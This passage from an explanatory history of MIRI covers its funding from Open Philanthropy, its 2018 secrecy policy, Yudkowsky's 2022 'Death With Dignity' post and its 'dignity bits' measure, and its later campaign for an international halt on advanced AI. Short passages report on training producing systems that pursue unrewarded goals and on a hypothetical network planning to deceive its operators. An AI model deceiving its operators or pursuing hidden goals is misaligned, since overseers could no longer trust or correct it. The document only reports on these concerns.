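The reviewers generally thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof-checking software that can reason about itself. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy judged the whole output to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations.

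It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They agreed less about its value in other cases. Some thought that solving MIRI's problems would be useful but that progress would be difficult. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

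The comparison with a graduate student may be a little unfair, because a student in an established field usually starts with a well-defined problem. Much of MIRI's work was finding a precise question to ask, and a good question can look trivial once someone has stated it.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. The prediction came true, but if the reviewers would have been unimpressed either way, their verdict and MIRI's correct prediction were little evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. Open Philanthropy could not find a compelling alternative to asking experts and talking at length with MIRI and other safety researchers.

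Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, despite "strong reservations" about the research. It was unsure of its assessment, and few other funders were likely to support the research if it was better than it looked. MIRI had also been writing about alignment in depth since 2001, when almost nobody else was, and had drawn useful people into the field. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years if it did not see a stronger case for the research.

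It saw one within about a year. MIRI had by then published logical induction, and a machine-learning researcher reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer but said the machine-learning community regarded this person as outstanding. Nobody of comparable standing who cared about AI safety had been so excited about MIRI's technical work before. In October 2017 the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made several other AI safety grants.

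Most of its advisers' arguments still left the funder sceptical of MIRI's research. But it only needed to believe that the research had a reasonable chance of being extremely valuable, not that it would probably work, and the review made this much easier to believe. One published result and one enthusiastic reader had helped raise MIRI's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. A year later, MIRI stopped publishing its research by default, which made it much harder to find another such reader.

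### Paying for research that nobody could read

Donors who fund anyone claiming to do vital but secret work will eventually fund someone who is deluded or idle. But if they refuse to fund secret work, they encourage researchers to publish ideas that may be dangerous.

They also lose one of the usual signs of trouble. Suppose that, among groups that normally publish, 20% of good projects and 80% of bad ones produce no papers for two years. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

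odds after two silent years = odds before × P(silence | good) / P(silence | bad)

If 20% of good projects and 80% of bad ones would publish nothing for two years, two silent years multiply the odds that a project is good by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. If a group hides its results by default, perhaps 95% of both good and bad projects will be silent. The ratio is then 1, so a donor who waits two years learns nothing from the silence about whether the project is good.

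Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave more than before. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 that February, including money added in November. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave $7,703,750, MIRI's largest grant up to that time.

| Grant | Amount | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | About one year | Doubt about its own negative assessment; MIRI's early work on the problem |
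| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Very positive review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee set the amount |

Open Philanthropy's explanations for the last two grants are only a few sentences long and mention no new research result. The foundation didn't necessarily ignore its 2016 warning, since it had found a stronger case for funding MIRI in 2017. But that case rested on work MIRI had done before it stopped publishing by default, and Open Philanthropy never explained publicly what the later research added to it.

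The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, the members read the organisations' submissions, discussed them, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. It explained that it had found it hard to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to oversee it properly.

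This matters for smaller donors, who might rely on a large donor to read secret research and vouch for it. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but it said that it was doing less vetting than it would like and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. Anyone who gave to MIRI assuming Open Philanthropy had checked the hidden work was relying on something the foundation had not promised.

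Some smaller donors lost patience. One, who published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities, made a significant donation to MIRI in 2017, although its work had already become harder to judge. In 2018, after years of support, this donor gave MIRI nothing because it disclosed so little, and also because it had a large budget and reserves.

None of this left MIRI short of money. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and, according to MIRI (2018), $2.1 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in 2018. It forecast spending $4.8 million in 2019. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grants came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budget for the next two years. It also received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected from it. MIRI didn't explain the shortfall, so we can't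 assume secrecy caused it.

By the time of its 2020 update, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year. More than two-thirds of it, $4.38 million, came from Open Philanthropy, with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million, partly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and wanted to settle its plans before making a case to donors.

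Soares had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to raise money, but MIRI raised far more than it had when it published by default. It might have raised even more if it had kept publishing. More clearly, it came to depend heavily on one foundation, whose staff admitted that they found MIRI hard to judge.

### Recruits, readers and critics

In 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring ten research staff over the next two years. By November 2018 its research staff had grown by two, and MIRI said reaching ten was ambitious but still possible. The research team had nearly 20 people by the end of 2019, so it grew despite the secrecy.

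MIRI had to put a lot of effort into getting to know potential recruits, who could not read its unpublished research. In 2018 it took on six interns and 30 summer fellows. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the separate organisation that had taken over its rationality training. Open Philanthropy gave it $150,000 for a programme that helped programmers retrain for AI safety. Shlegeris also helped with recruiting. Newcomers had to live in Berkeley to join the projects MIRI found most exciting, and had to decide whether to move there without seeing the research.

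No figures show who decided against joining MIRI. A programmer with a good job elsewhere might reasonably want to read about a project before spending several years on it. The people most willing to join without reading about the work first probably already trusted MIRI's judgement, and they may not have been the best at noticing its mistakes. Soares said he still wanted recruits whose taste in research was fairly close to MIRI's.

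He admitted that MIRI would find it harder to collaborate with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and suggested that such people get in touch or join. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the best case for that solution. It argues that one central organisation, open internally but closed to outsiders, could let the best researchers share ideas without releasing dangerous ones, but says that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role.

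MIRI's published work suggests how much other researchers might have gained from the rest. In 2018 MIRI announced a paper on "inner alignment" by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. The paper, published in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, analyses a worry that Soares shared, that training may produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Because the paper was public, researchers at other organisations could adopt its vocabulary, dispute its claims and look for examples of the problem. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was not representative of its research overall, so the unpublished projects may have been less useful to outsiders. But Soares's claim that few people would benefit from MIRI's ideas does not fit this case.

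The loss of feedback is probably the most serious cost, though also the hardest to measure. Logical induction received its most enthusiastic outside review after MIRI had made it public. The projects that began in 2017 had no public review, so when they stalled, MIRI could ask only its own staff and the people it chose to trust what was wrong.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Some of the social cost became public in October 2021, when Jessica Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and worked on logical induction. Taylor (2021) recalled that MIRI became very secretive around 2017, when its leaders began to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them.

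Taylor and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because somebody on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They could describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor was also discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the subject seriously might make AI come sooner.

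MIRI's rule seems poorly designed even for its own purpose, though many people accept similar rules for classified work at governments and military contractors. The rule mainly hid who was on a secret project, and an outsider could have learned very little from that about how to build AI. Researchers could have said they had a secret project without saying what it was.

The rule also conflicts with the best argument for the 2018 policy. Soares wanted researchers to share ideas with colleagues first and worry about the danger only before releasing them more widely. Researchers lose much of that benefit if they may not ask what their colleagues are working on. But Taylor left before MIRI announced the policy, so we can't tell from her account whether the rule was still in force when most of the hidden work took place.

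Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017. Psychedelic drugs were involved, but she thought MIRI's atmosphere had also contributed, because for more than a year she had been encouraged to consider that something as simple as a blog post might destroy the world. But she also wrote in her post that she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google.

Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood in several places. As an example, he cited her description of him as saying that "we" must carry out a plan for using AGI. He explained that he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and that he had never been very confident in the plan. In that reply, he did not dispute her description of the secrecy rules.

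In a comment under her post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed her explanation of the illness. He argued that she and most of the other people whose breakdowns she described had been involved with a separate social circle, which drew in people from around MIRI and encouraged drug use and distrust of institutions. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. According to *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), her follow-up that December, readers' votes for her first post fell from above 200 to 61 after his comment, which reached 382 votes.

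Alexander's comment disputed Taylor's account of what made people ill, though many readers evidently thought it had discredited her altogether. It is a reason for caution about that account, but much less of a reason to doubt her claim that colleagues could not ask about each other's work, which could be true even if he was entirely right about the illnesses.

In the comments on Soares's reply, one person complained that MIRI couldn't decide whether it was a research organisation or an advocacy group. Another answered that it was obviously not an advocacy group, because "it basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

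### What outsiders can't find out

Soares could not say whether the project failed because of bad execution, a hard domain or a flawed theory. With access to the work, other researchers could at least have looked for signs of each. A programmer might have found that the code never did what the theory required, which would point to bad execution. A mathematician might have found a counterexample to one of the assumptions, which would count against the theory. If neither found a problem, and several independent groups got stuck in the same place, the most likely explanation would be that the domain was hard.

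Outsiders can't do any of this with only a few paragraphs of explanation, and they can't check whether the ideas were dangerous enough to justify hiding them. MIRI's staff could examine the records, but they had a stake in the answer, and MIRI had chosen them partly because they shared its taste in research. Another group considering an alternative to gradient descent may unknowingly repeat MIRI's mistake, or avoid the whole approach because of a mistake that was easy to correct.

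## What did the 2022 "Death With Dignity" post say, and was it meant seriously?

In early September 2021, nine months after MIRI said that its main project had largely failed, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, in an online chat. One guest asked what he would have researchers work on if he could reassign them. He said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

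MIRI published an edited transcript that November, so regular readers had seen the idea behind the April post almost five months earlier. Yudkowsky hoped for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved his picture of AI wrong in a helpful way. He thought the best way to prepare for one was to try to "die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the future he considered most likely.

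### The November 2021 discussion

When another guest asked whether the trouble was mainly technical or social, Yudkowsky said it was technical. He expected the first group to build AGI to have three months to two years before somebody else built one, which he thought was too little time to align a system powerful enough to stop the others. DeepMind, Google's AI company, might get there first and be careful, and Anthropic, a newer company, might be careful too. But within a few years Facebook's researchers, hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code would also have AGI, and he couldn't see how the world would survive that.

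The guest replied that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that no remotely plausible amount of coordination would be enough, which left only a technical solution. He therefore saw little point in delay for its own sake. When someone suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he guessed it might gain three months or two years, and asked what use the extra time would be if everyone died anyway. He also worried that frightened governments would decide to build AGI themselves.

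He softened this a little in a preface, after the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch reminded him that people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky added that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. The transcript opens with Soares's estimate of about an 85% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. Soares said it could be only two years, or twenty, before he heard that some group was on the brink.

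Yudkowsky had a low opinion of other alignment research. He thought Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were "all wrong", but that Christiano was one of the few people who had any, and that with ten more like him something might go right. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, would in Yudkowsky's view get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky praised a few results, including Jessica Taylor's design for an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. He thought most of the rest was fake, pointless or predictable.

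One guest who let MIRI use his name, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, was much more hopeful. He wanted people to run only software that came with a machine-checked proof that it would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what the proof would establish. You can prove a limit on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but those errors aren't what would kill people. Omohundro answered that engineers can describe many dangers precisely, such as a robot butler leaving the house. That seems right for dangers of that kind, but it doesn't help much with a system whose dangerous plans nobody has thought of.

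Yudkowsky evidently still favored secrecy after MIRI's private research had failed. He had "a few stupid ideas" that he wanted to test with machine learning, but he said they would need a sizeable project with staff he could trust and results that stayed private, and he knew of nowhere to run one. He also wished that AI companies would promote researchers who kept their discoveries to themselves, because people had to publish to get ahead.

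MIRI published further debates over the winter, in which Yudkowsky kept using the word "dignity". In one he ranked some ways for an AI company to fail. A company might train a system to accept correction in simple situations and hold back some harder ones as a test. Training on the harder ones too would be less dignified, because nothing would be left to check the result against. Seeing the system behave badly in the test and carrying on anyway would be worse, and never having thought of a test would be worse still. At this stage, "dignity" meant roughly how competent and serious people were while they failed. The last debate, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared on 2 March, a month before the post.

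### What Yudkowsky wrote on 1 April 2022

Yudkowsky began the LessWrong post by saying it was obvious that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He considered survival out of reach, so he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

"MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't," Yudkowsky wrote. This went further than MIRI's 2020 statement, in which Soares had given up on one project but still had some hope for its theory. The words "at least" were a dig at everyone else. Yudkowsky saw no chance that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" would work before DeepMind destroyed the world.

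He discussed Olah's work at more length, as an example of how a good idea might fail. In his scenario, it one day enables somebody at DeepMind to warn that a huge network, already weeks into training, might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody can tell them, because detecting that a system may be planning deception doesn't show how to build one that won't. They continue the training because the warning is uncertain and their competitors are close behind, and the warning signal soon disappears.

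Yudkowsky still thought this was better than a world without Olah, where probably nobody would have tried to produce the warning. If the managers had heard it and backed off, that would have been better still, although he expected Facebook would then destroy the world about a year later.

He defended MIRI in the same way. Before it tried, he argued, nobody could be sure the problems were too hard, and it would have been much sadder to face the end wondering whether a serious effort would have been enough. Thanks to that effort, some people now understood why training an AI to look friendly would not make it friendly once it became far more capable, though he didn't expect anyone to listen to them.

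The view that somebody had to try is hard to dispute. But Yudkowsky also called MIRI's work the only attempt at the real problems that anyone would ever make, a much bigger claim that assumes Christiano, Olah and everyone else were working on something easier or irrelevant.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI had singled out for praise in 2020, challenged Yudkowsky on this record in the comments. She thought MIRI had been too keen on logic and had mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how a system can learn from data. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had deliberately started with mathematics, where even inexperienced people can recognise a wrong answer, to train researchers for problems where wrong answers are harder to recognise. Kosoy asked why, if this was training, MIRI had not moved on to the real problems. Soares had given a different explanation in 2016, that logic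 was the best available tool for describing what programs do, though both explanations may be true.

Yudkowsky admitted that the "real subtext" of the new goal was still survival. If he was wrong about something fundamental, and the error was a lucky one, humanity's ability to use that luck would depend on how much dignity it had been heading for. For example, a company that can partly read its systems' plans, and whose managers listen to bad news, could use an unexpected breakthrough that a company with neither advantage would probably waste.

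He then told readers not to count on this. When someone is wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than expected, rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel. He wanted people to keep doing whatever improved the odds, but to attach their feelings to something they could get. He wrote that a person who earned humanity one dignity point would personally die with a hundred.

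### Counting dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit, partly as a joke, and the unit turned out to be useful. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and the log odds in base 2 are

L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

A project earns as many bits of dignity as it adds to L, compared with what would have happened without it. If a project raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, the odds roughly double, from 1:999 to 1:499, so the project earns log₂(999/499), or about 1 bit.

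| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 1.17 |

Solving the equation for p gives p = 1/(1 + 2^−L). The graph of p against L is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Yudkowsky called it the logistic success curve, a phrase he had used in the title of a 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. One more bit adds nearly 17 percentage points to a 50% chance of survival, but only a tenth of a point to a 0.1% chance. He said this was why he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival had looked about 50% likely.

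It also explains why he thought people needed a different way to measure progress when the chance of survival was very low. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 0.2% looks like almost nothing, but it roughly doubles the odds, a gain of one bit. Ten such projects would raise a 0.1% chance to slightly better than even. Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and a good deal of bad news to take them away.

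Christiano disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked this measure. He asked readers to suppose that Yudkowsky put the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano put it at 20%. Researchers then have great success in making sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI system, a problem both men consider very important. Christiano's estimate might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would then be crediting the advance with ten times as much as Yudkowsky in percentage points, but with nearly the same amount in bits (1.17 versus 1.01).

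They could therefore agree about the value of a piece of research while disagreeing completely about whether humanity would survive. Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives you about 3.3 bits of information, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

Thomas Kwa offered a model in which this works exactly. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T. The quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean m and spread s. The chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)), and its natural log odds are (m − T)/s. Raising the average quality by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds wherever the threshold is, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about T will give the same work the same credit. This result depends on the shape of the curve.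 With a normal distribution, the same improvement adds more to the log odds the further away the threshold is, so the pessimist would give it more credit.

People can also disagree about how many bits a project earns. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky mostly agreed on this, and that they disagreed mainly about how doomed humanity was to begin with. But Yudkowsky had said a few months earlier that Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, and someone who believes that may give research based on them very few bits. The measure separates whether a project helps from whether the world is doomed anyway, but people still have to answer both questions. One reader pointed out that nobody had produced estimates rigorous enough to justify doing arithmetic with them.

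A commenter also pointed out that maximising average dignity, which is measured in log odds, can make survival less likely. Suppose a gamble would leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, each equally likely. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the gamble's average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the guaranteed 0.5%, so someone maximising average dignity would refuse the gamble.

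Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to betting. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, even though the bet gains on average. He should bet part of his money each time and let the winnings build up. Yudkowsky said that in the long run people should maximize plain probability, and aim for bits only while their chances are very low. So the measure is a rule of thumb for people with very poor odds and more work ahead of them, and it shouldn't decide a final choice between two plans.

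### False hope, lies and ethics

Yudkowsky wrote the rest of the post as answers to imaginary questions. Asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he replied, "Don't be ridiculous," because giving up would not improve the log odds. He was himself taking some time partly off, but he wrote that anyone who fought a little longer would die with a little more dignity.

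The next questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to assume that the strong arguments against it are wrong, since everyone is dead anyway if they are right. Yudkowsky thought that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption, and that they assume away each new unpleasant fact they meet. If they rely on five independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a situation that has a one in 100,000 chance of being real. He thought that a lucky surprise, if one came, would probably not be one they had assumed, and that they would not be ready for it.

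He also thought that plans in this field nearly always work less well than expected. If he felt completely certain that a scheme would succeed, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and he would give no chance to one that seemed 40% likely to work. He compared alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, where first attempts often go wrong. He offered no data for these percentages, which are best read as a strong warning against optimism.

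Yudkowsky was strict about not lying. He thought people shouldn't run through the streets wailing, because that makes the belief look foolish, but they shouldn't pretend that everything is fine either. If good people lie whenever it seems useful, he argued, nobody can rely on what they say, and they would struggle to coordinate when real hope appeared. He said he had spent some time trying not to panic people, and it hadn't particularly worked.

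The questioner keeps pressing for a cold calculation in favour of lying, until Yudkowsky tells him never to reason with expected utilities again. (An expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability.) He argued that some people hear "rob a bank and give the money to the poor" and consider only the benefit to the poor. They forget other consequences, such as the chance of getting caught, the damage to trust and what happens if others do the same. He thought such people would do less harm if they followed their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

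Yudkowsky wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He said he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would actually save the world, and that in real life no such act exists. His good conduct therefore depended partly on a factual judgement, and someone who shared his pessimism but not that judgement might behave very differently. He knew this was a danger. When the questioner in the post says that some of his self-proclaimed fans don't seem so safe, he answers that he failed to teach them whatever it is he knows.

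A commenter suggested desperate measures, such as halting the world's supply of computer chips or letting one researcher control an electrode wired to another's pleasure centres, though he admitted that the odds were low. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing and almost certainly have everybody die anyway. He preferred that people protect the reputations of those who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a miracle. When the same commenter asked about enhancing human intelligence, Yudkowsky doubted there was time but favoured starting, which seemed "a bit more dignified".

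### Which parts were the joke?

In the last exchange of the post, the questioner notices the date and asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters really get that desperate. The relieved questioner asks which world to believe in, and Yudkowsky answers that the way to decide is to work out what is true and consider nothing else. Just beforehand, he had said that he wanted to give people an easy line of retreat.

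Several readers couldn't tell what Yudkowsky meant. One argued that if he thought things were this desperate, his answer was a lie of the kind he had condemned a few paragraphs earlier. Yudkowsky replied that lies are intended to deceive. He said that if he claims to be a teapot and everyone knows he isn't, he hasn't lied, and that 1 April is an unusually good day for saying such things. The reader asked what exactly everyone was supposed to know in this case, which was a fair question, since people in the comments were asking what he meant.

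Rob Bensinger answered most of this question in a comment that he showed to Yudkowsky and Soares before posting, and that both endorsed. As far as he knew, only the title and the last answer were jokes. In the title, Yudkowsky announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, which sounded funny and made little sense, because neither a high estimate of doom nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky honestly described his beliefs and sincerely suggested that people who shared his pessimism try the same frame of mind.

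Bensinger then addressed possible misunderstandings, writing that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk from AI or made pessimism a permanent part of its identity. Its researchers didn't have to think in terms of dignity or share anyone's estimate of the chance of doom, and they could choose their own research directions without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares. But much of MIRI's research leadership did think that humanity's chances were very low, and would make decisions accordingly.

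Soares was already pessimistic in 2014, before he became MIRI's executive director, when the *Financial Times* reported his view that there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger recalled that Soares became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some important people in AI had impressed him, but later lost that hope. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post in 2022 because he and Soares had become gloomier still and less sure what to do about it. They had also come to think that candid conversation was one of the better hopes left.

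The "0%" in the post was not literal either. Doubling a chance of exactly zero leaves it at zero, so no project could ever earn a bit on the log-odds measure. Yudkowsky was rounding, though he didn't say from what figure. He wrote that a scheme with a 0.1% chance would be an improvement, which suggests that his own estimate was lower. In another comment, Bensinger said that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's estimate was as low as one in a billion. He didn't find one in 100,000 unbelievable, though it was much lower than his own estimate.

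At least one large publication misunderstood the joke in the title. TIME (2023) reported that Yudkowsky had announced that MIRI was changing its mission to "Death With Dignity", had estimated the chances of human survival at 0%, and had not been joking. TIME was right that his pessimism was serious, but MIRI had not adopted that mission.

To show that MIRI's staff did not all agree with Yudkowsky, Bensinger cited a survey he had run in May 2021. He had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The question covered extinction, but also futures in which people survive and AI wastes most of what they might have achieved, so these figures are not estimates of extinction alone.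 One respondent found the wording confusing because it could even cover a future far better than the present, if that future could have been better still.

Someone who answered 70% could therefore have thought humanity would probably survive. All five gave answers well above the median of 30% among the 44 people who replied, but three were far from the near-certainty in Yudkowsky's post. The survey was eleven months old by then, although Bensinger didn't think opinions at MIRI had changed much. He had sent it to 17 people there, so most of them either didn't reply or didn't name their employer, and he warned that the five might be much gloomier or much more hopeful than the rest.

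## What did MIRI do after 2022?

After giving up its research plan in 2020, MIRI spent about two years looking for a replacement and didn't find one it believed in. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments and the public, and by 2026 it was campaigning for a worldwide halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI.

### Two years without a main project

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI continued its research on a smaller scale, published debates, and helped set up a shared office for other groups. One of these was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs safety experiments on current AI models. MIRI often suggested that researchers and engineers apply to Redwood if they didn't fit MIRI's more unusual work.

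MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. Its newsletter lapsed in July 2022 and resumed in April 2024. A colleague later recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares were both working on a technical research agenda every day in 2020, and that neither was by 2023.

### A better reception than expected

Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, more impressive than they had expected. After the launches, they thought it more plausible that people could build AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

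In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and many non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

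Later that year Malo Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking attendees for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

All this was good evidence that influential people would now discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to stop building AI. The three company heads who signed the statement went on developing more capable models.

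### The January 2024 strategy

In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority" and that Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive. Soares became president. Bourgon set out the new strategy in January 2024.

MIRI's main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Public communication was mainly a way to bring about that agreement. MIRI would still fund research, but some of it would support the policy work, and Bourgon expected research to be a lower priority than policy and communication.

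If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. Bourgon thought this groundwork was worth laying even if nobody acted on it soon, because a serious but survivable AI disaster might change politicians' minds. In May 2024 MIRI described its aim more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down work on the most capable AI systems everywhere.

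Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought that humanity should attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to use the time gained from a halt to enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. According to a footnote to the strategy, others at MIRI had different levels of hope about this.

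### Had Yudkowsky changed his mind?

He had changed his position on coordination, which he had ruled out as a solution in 2021. Bourgon's explanation for MIRI's change was that a halt would so obviously be hard to agree on and enforce that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution, even though nobody had made much progress on one. MIRI then lost more of its hope in the technical work and gained some in communication, which had been moderately successful. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like the new plan "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

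Seeking an enforced international halt is consistent with the "Death With Dignity" post. Yudkowsky had assumed in the post that if one company backed off, another would soon destroy the world anyway. A halt would bind all of them, so it would address that problem if governments agreed to it. The post also recommended choosing a plan that will probably fail if the alternatives are worse.

Bourgon's strategy did not address another of Yudkowsky's worries from 2021, that frightened governments might decide to build AGI themselves. By June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was urging the US government to do roughly that. Rob Bensinger replied that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and should instead lead an alliance to stop its development. His proposal would avoid the danger if governments followed it,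 but MIRI has been working hard to alarm governments and can't control how they respond.

### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, hired to manage MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities, and MIRI printed her dissent as a footnote to the strategy. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but she thought research was its greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people to do experiments.

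She wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards and on how to measure whether a system meets them, rather than return to its old programme. MIRI could also use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for this. She thought government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies needed strong technical arguments, preferably based on evidence, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

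In his *Written statement* to the Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) unintentionally gave Thiergart's argument some support. He introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe, a month after MIRI had announced that such research was no longer its priority. MIRI's standing with policymakers came partly from work it was leaving behind, so Thiergart could reasonably worry about how long that standing would last.

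Others objected in the comments. One reader thought that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and that this was too few to conclude the research was hopeless. Another worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was very hard, and the field then seemed to make progress, nobody would believe its other warnings. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI should say what it believed and lose credibility if it was wrong. The employee also admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment could be solved in time. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on MIRI's pessimism about research.

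### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

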